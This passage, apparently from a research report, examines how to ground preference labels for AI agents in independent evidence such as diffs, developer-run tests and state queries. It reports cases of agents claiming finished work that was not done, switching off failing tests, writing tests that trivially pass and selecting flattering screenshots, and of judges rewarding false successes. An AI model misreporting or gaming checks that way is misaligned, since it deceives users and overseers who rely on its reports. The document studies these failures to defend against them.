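Yang and colleagues describe a user whose program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added calls to a setup routine and reported that the tables would now exist before the program looked for them. A diff would have confirmed the new calls, but the routine threw away every block of database commands because each began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after a restart. In another session, an agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the page that ran the search still explicitly requested 100.

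A diff can also show real work in the wrong place. One user wanted a card to display the reason for an error. The agent edited a similar-looking list on the settings page, then described the edit as a change to the card. Yang and colleagues classed 28 of 339 claims (8.3%) as crediting information or work to the wrong source, object or version. To catch these errors, a rater needs the user's request next to the diff and some way to check whether the program ever runs the changed lines.

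### Tests and their scope

A test runs part of a program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. If the developer runs the test on a clean copy of the final code, the result shows whether the code behaves as expected under the conditions of that test.

Agents often apply such results to conditions that weren't tested. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, a rebuilt plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a mock, a simple stand-in for the real service. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally without hanging, and it hung as soon as the user tried it. In another session, the agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. However, the code skipped the indexes for any table that already had a certain kind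 of key, and neither test covered such a table.

The rater still has to work out what a passing check covers, and can make the same mistake as the agent. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, separates recording the facts of a check from interpreting their scope. In one of Gao's experiments, all 122 returned labels were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond the scope they were authorised to judge. A correct verdict can therefore rest on a poor reading of the evidence, and the same reading may fail on the next run.

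Writing a test's scope next to its result helps raters. A rater learns more from "Start-up test passed with a mock service" than from a green tick, and is less likely to take the test as proof that the plugin works with the real service.

### Evidence that the agent neither writes nor selects

An agent that controlled the evidence could mislead a rater with it, just as it can with its own report, so **the agent must neither write nor select the evidence**. Agents break this rule in ordinary work when they write their own tests, edit existing ones or pick which screenshots to attach, often with no sign of bad intent.

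Tests that an agent writes for its own code tend to be too easy. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a task on a program that processes incoming mail. To check whether an agent's tests could catch a fault, the researchers replaced the body of the mail-handling function with a single line that returned zero. GPT-5.4's test used messages that the program had already seen. It checked that the function returned zero, made no calls to the mail server and left two messages in the mailbox, so a function that did nothing passed. The reference tests required the function to act, for example by deleting two of three messages.

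In mutation testing, a developer deliberately breaks the code, for instance by changing a "less than" to a "greater than", and checks that at least one test fails. This gives the developer some idea of how good an agent's tests are. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends it especially when a single agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges whether the tests are good enough. Some changes don't affect the code's result, so the tests aren't necessarily weak if none of them fails.

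However, mutation testing can't correct for an agent misreading the request. The agent will probably build the same misreading into both the code and the tests, so they will agree. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) addresses this by instructing verifiers to work out the expected answer from the specification, without following the agent's method or calling its functions.

Agent-written tests have two further weaknesses. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to add mocks than the other contributors it studied, which may make their tests less effective at checking real interactions. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used an automatic analysis to look for tests that might be flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. The analysis flagged agents' tests more often than humans' tests, at an average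 rate of 0.435 compared with 0.301. These are only suspected cases, and the difference came mainly from random values and file access.

Flaky tests show why selection is a problem even when every piece of evidence is genuine. Suppose a test passes one time in three. If the developer runs it once, the rater has a 33% chance of seeing a pass. If the agent runs it five times and may show its best result, the chance rises to

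$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%$$

The agent didn't fake anything, but the rater learns very little from the pass.

Editing an existing test can be legitimate. In the migration example, tests that call the old library directly have to change, but switching off three failing tests only hides the failures. The developer can reveal the failures in Run B by restoring the original tests and running them on the final code. If the original tests can no longer run, a person or model other than the agent should write or approve the replacements, and the rater should see changes to the tests separately from changes to the program.

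SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems from real projects, goes further and keeps its tests hidden from the model. Some tests fail on the original code and pass only after the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and are there to catch damage to the rest of the program. A test's failure before the fix is evidence that it can fail, and there was no such evidence for GPT-5.4's mail test.

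An agent that chooses when to take screenshots can use them to mislead. For example, it can show a completed form that it hasn't submitted. The harness should therefore take the screenshots, at every step or at fixed intervals. For anything interactive, the verifiers in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* must also click or type something themselves and confirm that the state changes, because a page that loads may still not work.

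### When the developer's tests are wrong

Keeping the agent away from the tests doesn't make the tests correct. The clearest figures on faulty tests come from two OpenAI audits. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 500 SWE-bench problems chosen from 1,699 candidates, each of which three engineers had already screened for faulty tests. OpenAI then had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts.

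They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details the task never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name failed immediately. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

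Those 138 problems were the ones a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 if none of the others had flaws.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of that benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI investigators examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The closer review covered only the flagged tasks, so it would have missed any faults the filter overlooked.

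A faulty test affects a preference label differently depending on whether it is too strict or covers too little. If the test is too strict, an agent can fix the bug, report this truthfully, and still fail. The rater can't distinguish this from a false claim of success, so the label penalises an accurate report. If the test covers too little, an incomplete fix passes and the evidence appears to confirm an overclaim. The engineers picked low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, while the AI-assisted review picked it in 4.1%, so the errors that let overclaims through may be harder to spot.

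Raters should therefore see the output of a failed test as well as the verdict. If the output shows that a function called `get_annotation` is missing, the rater may notice that the task never asked for one, which they couldn't tell from the verdict alone.

### The state the agent leaves behind

A log entry can record that an operation finished even though the world isn't in the intended state. To check the state itself, the developer runs a script that reads the database, file system or server after the agent has stopped. One part of *AgentSWE* checked the claims that newly edited agents made while running against logs, system state and output files, and found at least one contradiction in 13 of the 33 runs that had delivered an agent.

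A state query can mislead if it checks the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The system was healthy, but it was still running the older version, and the new one hadn't started. Another agent reported that its fix was already on a pull request, but that pull request had been closed and merged more than an hour before the fix existed. In both cases the query has to name the exact version, since a service can be healthy while running an older one.

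The developer also has to know what the right state looks like. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write programs that check other agents' work. In one example, Claude Code carried out the requested exchange in a live environment and saved the resulting state. Its checker then judged runs correctly by comparing them with that state. A checker written in a different harness had no usable expected state and rejected all nine correct runs.

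When no such script exists, developers often give a model judge screenshots instead. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested this on 931 runs by phone agents in 68 Android apps. Thirty combinations of judging method and model agreed with human verdicts in 76% to 91% of cases.

To find what judges in general get wrong, Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five methods misjudged. When the judges used GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and seven were successes that no screenshot showed. In one, the agent had added songs to a playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so the judges concluded that it had failed. When the judges used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78 such runs. Only one was a success that no screenshot showed, while 71 were failed runs that the judges approved. In one of these, the agent had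 typed a note under the right file name but never saved it, so the screen looked right even though the file didn't exist.

A short script that read the queue or looked for the file would have settled both cases. Wang and colleagues also trained the same phone agent with different sources of reward. With scripts that inspected the phone's state, its best success rate on the easier tasks was 54.6%. With three different model judges looking at screenshots, it was between 39.9% and 45.4%. The comparison favours the scripts because they also scored the final results, and Wang and colleagues treat 54.6% as an upper bound. Many benchmarks use model judges because scripts have to be written separately for each task.

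Two of the model judges were equally accurate, at 88.8%, but one approved fewer failed runs. The agent trained on that judge's verdicts reached 42.6%, against 39.9% for the other, but the difference disappeared when Wang and colleagues compared the final versions of the two agents on the full set of tasks. The results therefore do not clearly show that wrongly approving a failure does more harm than wrongly rejecting a success.

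For robots, there is often no database to query, so the final state has to be observed through cameras. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, labelled 1,117 videos of real robots by whether the camera showed enough to judge the task. Over a third of the single views gave only partial evidence or, in rare cases, insufficient evidence. When the decisive part of the scene was out of view, nearly all the evaluation models got worse at telling whether the robot was moving closer to completing the task or further from it.

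Additional cameras made up for much of this. Liang and colleagues tested five evaluators that accept separate inputs from three cameras, and all five did better with a poor main view and two other views than with one good view alone. The same probably holds for software agents, where a test result, a diff and a state query each show something the others don't.

### Expert review of work that passes

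Code can pass its tests and still be unfit for use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

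Some of the objections were about style or the project's conventions. More seriously, the maintainers found that some patches broke other code and others passed every test without solving the original problem. Even when a patch passes its tests, a claim that it is "ready to merge" has only about an even chance of being true.

METR notes several limits on what this result shows. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, which human contributors normally get. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

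To measure errors in expert judgement, METR gave the same maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR divided the approval rates for AI patches by this figure, so a raw rate of 34% would count as 50%. The maintainers seemed to agree more on how close a patch was to acceptance than on whether to accept it, and rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way there. If an expert rejects one patch and approves another, the difference may reflect the expert's taste about the last 20%.

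METR also looked for tests that rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of those problems. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because the two groups asked different questions. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether the tests had wrongly rejected particular patches in a small sample. As agents improve, bad tests will presumably cause a growing share of their remaining failures, so when a strong agent fails a test, it is worth checking the test.

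To ground a label, the developer should choose the expert, and the expert should form a view of the work before reading the agent's description of it. The engineers in the SWE-Bench Pro audit worked in a similar order, judging each task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis.

### Work that nothing can execute

Research summaries, business plans and long policy documents have no test suite. One approach is that of OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls this resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

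An overall grade mixes facts with taste, though, and a confident summary can gain on taste what it loses on facts. It is better to separate the two before anyone gives a preference. Suppose an agent summarises 40 studies of a school tutoring programme:

| Claim | What an independent check finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "I read all 40 studies" | The log shows that the agent opened 31 | Contradicted |
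| "The largest study found a gain of four months" | An expert opens the study and finds that figure | Supported |
| "Smaller groups caused the gain" | No study separated group size from extra teaching time | Not settled |
| "The programme deserves more money" | An expert can check the reasons, but the conclusion depends on priorities | Opinion |

The log can still show which documents the agent opened, as in OverclaimBench, although opening a file doesn't prove that the agent took in its contents. An expert can check whether each source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the agent left out contrary results. The expert should pick which citations to check, because an agent that offers three examples for inspection has selected the evidence itself.

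An expert can check more of a plan than first appears. They can add up the hours and compare them with the available staff, see whether any step relies on something scheduled for later, and compare the prices with real quotes. At the time of labelling, though, they can only forecast whether the plan will succeed. In a long document, an expert can look for contradictions between chapters, missing sections and figures that don't match their tables.

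Emphasis, tone and which risks are worth taking remain matters of opinion. Preference labels are a reasonable way to record these opinions, as long as the rater doesn't treat them as facts. Experts disagree even on simpler questions. The people who judged the phone runs for Wang and colleagues only had to decide whether a task had succeeded, and any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time. Agreement about the quality of a strategy document is unlikely to be higher.

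### Marking a claim as not settled

If the only options are "true" and "false", a rater with no evidence has to guess, and will usually mark a plausible claim true. When Yang and colleagues labelled claims as faithful or unfaithful, they left a claim unresolved if the evidence was missing or couldn't establish the facts. In their collection of claims that users had challenged, 56 of 395 (14%) were left unresolved.

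Liang and colleagues do the same when no camera shows whether a robot achieved an effect, and leave such cases out of their scores for task state. The verifier instructions in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* require a verifier that can't run the decisive check to write "unverified", followed by what it couldn't check and why.

A good "not settled" mark therefore includes the claim, why nobody could check it, and what check would settle it. For the tutoring summary, the entry might read: "The claim that smaller groups caused the gain is not settled, because every study changed group size and teaching time together. A study that varied only group size would settle it." The next rater can then tell whether the evidence was missing or somebody forgot to check.

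The evaluation tool has to let the judge report that the evidence is insufficient, because a judge without this option will answer anyway. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, and none had an interface that allowed this. Even when the camera showed nothing of the task, most of the evaluators that compared pairs of images still reported progress.

When the evidence doesn't settle a fact, a rater should still fault a report that states it as certain. In a session that Yang and colleagues describe, a user's audio player was silent, and a helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. The final report stated flatly that the component "doesn't carry audio data". Nothing in the records showed that this component was the cause, and later repairs didn't settle the question either. A rater should mark the cause as not settled and count the statement against the report,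 because the agent presented a suspicion as a finding. Of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 25 presented an unproven explanation as established.

The mark can also do harm if raters use it too readily. One agent reported that installing a package had created a particular file. The records showed that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the installation had succeeded. Installing the package normally creates this file, so the human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards. If raters demanded a separate check for every ordinary consequence of a command, agents would have good reason to fill their reports with pointless confirmations, the overjustification that Lang and colleagues warned about.

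## Presenting the evidence to raters and checking that they use it

A rater can have good evidence and still rely on the agent's report, as Greenblatt's model reviewers sometimes did. How much the evidence affects the label depends partly on when the rater sees it and which questions the rater has to answer.

### What each layout rewards

In the migration example, a rater who sees both the message and the code will probably value Run B somewhere between 7 modules, its value based on the code alone, and 9.4, its value based on the message alone. Run A's value is 8. The layout of the evidence affects where in that range the rater places Run B.

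A rater who reads the report before the evidence forms an expectation from the report and may not fully correct it afterwards. If the rater moves only halfway from the report to the evidence, they value Run B at 8.2, slightly above Run A. They have to move at least 58% of the way to rate Run A higher. So with this order, raters can still reward a message that sounds finished, even after seeing all the evidence.

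If the evidence comes first, the rater already knows that seven modules changed before reading the agent's claim that all ten did. The contradiction is easier to notice, and the rater may hold it against the agent. But a confident message can also make raters doubt their reading of the code. They might wonder, for instance, whether the other three modules needed changing. If the message moves the rater a fifth of the way back toward the agent's account, Run B's value rises to about 7.5.

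The developer can avoid both problems by withholding the report until the rater has scored the work, then locking that score. The rater then checks the report's claims against the evidence.

| Layout | Value of Run B | Share of raters who prefer Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 9.4 | 80% |
| Report first, rater moves halfway to the evidence | 8.2 | 55% |
| Evidence first, report pulls the rater a fifth of the way back | 7.5 | 37% |
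| Work scored before the report appears | 7 | 27% |

The sizes of the two pulls are invented, and real raters will differ. But in the last layout, the agent's report does not affect the score for the work.

If the developer withholds the agent's report, the rater may not know where to look in a change that covers two hundred files. A list of changed files from the version-control software can provide some of that guidance. If the report is itself the work, as with a research summary, the developer can't withhold it, and the rater has to start with its claims.

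The developer also has to decide whether raters make one overall choice or give separate scores. Suppose Run B had migrated nine modules and reported ten. A rater who makes a single choice has to weigh one extra module against a false claim. Two careful raters could decide this differently, and their labels wouldn't show why. If a rater cares more about the extra work, the overall choice rewards the overclaim too. Separate scores record both the nine modules and the false claim, and the developer can apply the same weights to them for all raters.

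### Outcome bias

Evidence about results can also distort a judgement. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students read about other people's decisions under uncertainty and how they turned out. In one case, a doctor decided to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew everything relevant that the doctor had known, but they still rated decisions as better thought out, and the people who made them as more competent, when the result was good.

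Students told Baron and Hershey that outcomes shouldn't count in these ratings, but still let outcomes affect the ratings they gave. Telling raters to ignore the result is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Raters can safely know the result when they score the work, since migrating ten modules is better than migrating seven. Knowing it becomes a problem when they judge a decision, or whether the agent had grounds for a claim. Suppose an agent reports that all tests pass without having run them, and the developer then runs them and finds that they do. A rater who knows the tests pass may approve the report. This rewards the agent for a lucky guess, and guessing again could lead to a false report of success on the next task.

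Comparing two runs may make this worse. In the studies that used monetary gambles, students judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly. A rater who sees two runs side by side may similarly judge a reckless decision in one run more favorably because the other run failed.

To limit outcome bias, the rater should judge each of the agent's important decisions using only the tool log from before that decision, and see the final tests and diffs only afterwards. For each claim in the agent's report, the rater should then answer separately whether it is true and whether the agent had grounds for it at the time. Knowing the results can still bias the second answer, so it helps to show the rater what the agent had seen when it wrote the claim.

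### A rating form for the migration example

The form below has three parts, and the rater can't go back to an earlier one. It uses the fuller version of Run B's message and assumes that Run A's code passes the original tests.

| Question | What the rater can see | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Part 1: decisions** | | | |
| Did the agent switch off any tests, and was that sensible given what it knew? | Request, tool log up to that point | No tests switched off | Three switched off, not sensible because they were failing |
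| **Part 2: work** | | | |
| How many of the ten modules does the final code migrate? | Request, diff | Eight | Seven |
| How many of the original tests fail? | Developer's test run | None | Three |
| Which work would you rather receive? | All of the above | Preferred | |
| **Part 3: report** | | | |
| Is the claim about modules true? | Report, diff | Supported | Contradicted |
| Is the claim that all tests pass true? | Report, developer's test run | No such claim | Contradicted |
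| Is the claim about the pull request true? | Report, query of the pull request | No such claim | Supported |
| Did the agent have grounds for its claims? | Report, full tool log | Yes | No, the log shows the skipped tests |
| Does the report leave out a gap the user would want to know about? | Everything | No | Yes, the skipped tests |
| Which report leaves the user better informed? | Everything | Preferred | |

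Each remaining claim in Run B's message also gets its own row. The rater marks each claim "supported", "contradicted", "not settled" or "opinion", and must cite the line of the log, diff or test output behind that verdict. A second person can then check the verdict without repeating the whole review.

The questions are narrow because raters answer broad ones badly. *SCCGBench* (2026), a benchmark for code that calls web services, compared human answers with an automatic check using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. When annotators read the code and answered whether it "can run successfully", kappa was 0.05. It was 0.90 when they instead judged three specific things (the server's address, the path and the type of request) and a program combined their answers. Part of that improvement is to be expected, because the automatic check covered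 the same three things. The two annotators had agreed closely with each other on the broad question too, so agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right.

Even narrow questions about claims are harder to answer than questions about actions. For *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models revise their code between rounds of a competition, three of the researchers answered the same yes-or-no questions about 100 runs. GPT-5 matched the human majority in 91% of runs on whether the model had based its changes on analysis or testing. Agreement was lower, though still substantial, on whether the model had made unsupported claims about why it lost. To answer that question, the annotators had to decide what the competition logs could reasonably support, which is a matter of degree.

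The annotators for *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, followed a procedure close to part 2 of the form. They compared the original issue, a reference solution, the agent's code and the execution logs, and gave each complete task six separate scores from 0 to 2. A second researcher re-examined 48 cases blind and found one error. The annotators were professional programmers who averaged one task an hour, so their time and skill may explain the low error rate as much as the form does.

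### People who ran the code before voting

*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people compare models' code by running it. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the site runs each program in an isolated environment. It shows the results together only once both programs have finished, so a faster model gets no advantage. The user can click through the resulting web page or game and edit the code before voting for one answer, a tie or neither. Users can also vote on aspects such as correctness, efficiency and design. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

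In five months, the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models. Zhuo and colleagues dropped those with fewer than two turns and those in which no code ran, which left 4,731 votes. Two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, then relabelled 470 randomly chosen sessions. They ran every program and had ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original votes in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%. The programmers agreed with each other in 83.2% of cases, about as often as they agreed with the original votes.

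Most of the remaining disagreements came from pairs where both programs might work but handled inputs, errors or user interactions differently. Experts who tried different features could reasonably prefer different programs. Giving them all a fixed list of things to try would probably reduce these disagreements, but they might miss faults not covered by the list.

These figures show that people who run the code give fairly repeatable votes, but not that running it improved the votes, because the original voters and the experts all saw the results. A proper test would randomly assign people to see or not see the results of the same pairs, and compare their votes with a known right answer. Zhuo and colleagues didn't do this. Their argument that people misjudge code they haven't run relies on earlier research and on an example of two photo galleries whose code looks equally good until a browser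 displays them.

The site doesn't separate the model's report from the evidence either. It told the models to include a clear explanation with their code, so voters could have relied on the explanation as well as on the running program. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which someone used a running program, 72.0% lasted 30 seconds or less, which is enough time to see that a page loads but rarely enough to find out whether it saves what the user typed.

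### Model judges with and without execution results

Zhuo and colleagues did vary what raters saw in a second benchmark, BigCodeReward, but the raters were models. Fifteen models tried to predict the human votes, once from the code alone and once from the code plus its output, error messages and a screenshot. Each vote could be for one answer, the other, or a tie, so a random guess would be right about a third of the time.

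| Judge | Accuracy from code alone | Accuracy with execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the fifteen judges improved. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained the most on diagrams, rising from 56.4% to 76.5%, which makes sense because diagrams are hard to picture from their code. Two InternVL3 models got clearly worse. Zhuo and colleagues describe this as instability in handling text and images together, so a developer should test a judge with the evidence attached before relying on it. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

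The experiment has two limits as evidence for grounded labels. First, "accuracy" here means agreement with what users preferred after seeing the program run, so a judge without the screenshot had to predict a reaction to something it couldn't see. Some of the gain probably reflects the program's appearance more than whether the code is correct. Second, the judges' instructions had places for the code and the results but none for the model's own explanation, so the experiment didn't test whether evidence would outweigh a false report.

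### AI raters with search and code execution

A judge can also gather evidence itself. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) gave AI raters tools for checking answers. A model first decides which tools suit each answer. A fact-checking tool splits the text into individual claims and looks each one up on the web, and two others run code to test programs or calculations. A model then makes the final choice after seeing the tools' findings. If no tool seems useful, the ordinary rater decides alone.

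To test the fact-checking, Findeis and colleagues had a model write two long answers to each of 100 questions, then planted one to three errors in one answer in each pair, so they knew which answer should win. With a one-line instruction to pick the better text, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With longer instructions, which included writing its own answer first, it chose correctly 78% of the time without tools and 80% with them.

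Better instructions alone were enough to get most of the improvement over the simple rater. This is an easy first step for a developer, but it depends on the relevant facts being in the model's training data, which won't show whether an agent migrated ten modules in a private program. Three human annotators judged the same pairs. They called 18% of the pairs ties and were correct about 77% of the time when they picked a side.

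The tools helped much more with difficult programs. Each of the 310 pairs contained a correct solution and a wrong one written by GPT-4. Without tools, the raters picked the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, possibly because they favoured code in GPT-4's style. Code execution raised the accuracy of the rater with longer instructions from 38% to 72%.

In other cases the tools made little difference or did harm:

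- On 116 hard maths problems, the rater with longer instructions did better without tools than any of the versions with them. On a different set of maths problems, the tools raised its accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6%.
- On easy programs, where GPT-4-class raters were already right over 97% of the time, accuracy fell by up to 9 percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code-running process added noise.
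- Giving GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without the surrounding steps brought no notable improvement, and one version often failed to give its answer in the required format.
- On general chat and safety questions, agreement fell by less than 2%. In 9 of 30 errors that the researchers examined, the system had used the wrong tool, for example by checking the facts in two answers when it should have preferred a refusal.

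The third result suggests that a rater with access to evidence may not look for it, or may not know how to use it. The developer collects the evidence beforehand and puts it in the rating form next to the question it answers, so the rater doesn't have to decide whether to look for it.

### When judges prefer the false success

Advani provides the strongest evidence against trusting a judge that has the records. Five models read customer-service runs from tau2-bench and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

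Each judge worked under five sets of instructions. Three of them also worked with the task specification, which listed the actions the agent should have taken. The best result overall was 0.640.

| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | All of the agent's text removed | Whole run plus task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
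| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |

Removing the agent's closing message is a small test of withholding its self-report. Four of the five judges did slightly better without the message, as expected, but the gains are too small to rely on, and the set contained only about 200 relevant runs. Withholding the report keeps it from misleading the judge but doesn't help the judge understand the log.

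The same judges did worse when Advani compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both kinds of run, so a judge who looked only at completion should have scored them about the same. AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations of judge and instructions. This means the judges rated the honest failure worse in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs, so training on their preference labels would teach an agent to hide its failures.

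The judges in Advani's study saw the agent's calls and the responses to them, and some also saw the expected actions, but none saw the state of the database after the agent had stopped. The first half of Advani's conclusion that "judges do not lack information, they fail to use it" is therefore too strong. The judges did leave useful information unused, since a careful reader could often have found the failure by comparing the expected actions with the log. But the study doesn't show how they would have used a direct statement of the final state, such as "No refund exists for this order."

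Advani also understates how much the specification helped. He compares Claude Sonnet 4.5's score with the specification, 0.632, to its score of 0.640, but the 0.640 comes from runs without a closing message. On whole runs, which include that message, adding the specification raised the score from 0.576 to 0.632.

A second experiment used AppWorld and showed the judges only the names of the agent's calls, not the responses. The best AUROC was 0.537. However, the test compared false successes with honest failures. Neither kind of run succeeded, so a perfect judge of completion would score about 0.5, and a low score is weak evidence about whether judges can spot a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.274 to 0.368 are more worrying, because the model again rated the honest failures as worse than the false successes.

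For comparison, Advani trained simple classifiers on the words in each run. They reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks held out from training. If people review the 10% of runs that one classifier scores as most suspicious, they catch 72% of false successes, compared with 13% with the best judge. But half of the flagged runs are false alarms, and the classifier learns typical phrases without checking the work, so an agent could learn to avoid those phrases. The classifier can help a developer choose which runs to examine, but it shouldn't supply the label.

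### Convicting honest reporters

If judges give too much credit to confident reports, showing them a verified fact next to the report should help. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with a small game. Each round, a player presses one of two buttons, one of which earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result. After round four, the buttons may swap values, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen. The reports alone can't show whether the scorekeeper is lying.

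Nik Khah then added one verified record, such as a line showing that the actual payout in round five was zero and that the scorekeeper had reported zero. A scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so comparing the reported and actual payouts in one round is enough to prove whether the scorekeeper is honest or lying. The models had to answer "honest" or "lying" with a single letter.

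| Model | Lying scorekeeper caught | Honest scorekeeper called a liar, nothing changed | Honest scorekeeper called a liar, buttons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 26% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | About 94% | 16% | 24% |

Before the runs, Nik Khah set rules for when a result should count. Under a strict reading of those rules, the 38% counts, but the 58% and both of Llama's false-accusation rates don't. In the situation where the 38% was measured, Qwen 72B was right every time when the prompt stated what had happened, so its mistakes don't come from misreading the task.

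The accusations also depended on irrelevant details. When nothing had changed, Qwen 72B cleared an honest scorekeeper about 35 percentage points less often if the record covered round six instead of round five. Llama's answers depended on which letter stood for "honest".

The experiment used a toy game and older open models that had no chance to reason before answering. Judges that work through the evidence may well do better, and Nik Khah doesn't claim otherwise. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how often a judge rejects true reports. Suppose 30 of every 100 agent reports are false, and a judge catches all of them but also rejects 38% of the true ones. Nearly half of the roughly 57 reports it rejects are then accurate. An agent trained on those labels gains less from being accurate, and may start adding unnecessary proof to its reports.

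A judge may also reach the right verdict and then fail to act on it. In a separate prompt, the models had to pick between two new buttons, using reports from the same scorekeeper. In games where the Qwen models had correctly called the scorekeeper a liar, they still followed its reports more than 80% of the time. A judge could likewise mark an agent's claim as false in one answer, then prefer the run because of that claim in the next. The developer should therefore calculate the overall result from the separate scores instead of asking the judge for it.

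### Testing the raters

A developer can test whether a rater uses the evidence by changing the report and the evidence independently and seeing which change affects the verdict. Advani ran a small test that changed only the report. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success confidently, while the tool calls stayed the same. On the 45 runs that had contained explicit signs of failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict 11 times (24%).

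The migration example gives a full set of such test cases. The right answers are known in advance, so the developer can mix these cases in with ordinary ones:

| Test case | Score for the work | Verdict on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Run A's work with its own report | Eight modules | Accurate |
| Run A's work with Run B's report | Eight modules | False |
| A finished run with Run B's report | Ten modules | Accurate |
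| A finished run with a hesitant report | Ten modules | Accurate, if it denies nothing that the agent did |

If a rater scores Run A's work higher when it comes with Run B's report, the report is influencing the score. If the rater accepts Run B's report in both the second and third cases, the evidence isn't affecting the verdict. The third case also catches raters who have learned to distrust every claim of complete success, as Qwen 72B seemed to do with its scorekeeper. Without that case, a rater could appear accurate by calling every confident report false.

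The test cases should use the same layout as the real ones, because a judge that does well with a short, clean record may do badly with a long log. The developer should also show each pair in both orders, because a judge whose preference changes with the order isn't deciding on the evidence. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges did this.

The developer can also record whether human raters opened the evidence. BigCodeArena logs clicks, scrolling and keystrokes in the running programs, which would show whether someone voted without trying either program. These records can only identify raters who didn't look, because a rater can open a log without understanding it. The developer still needs the test cases to check the raters who did look.

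## Turning checked labels into a reward for accurate reporting

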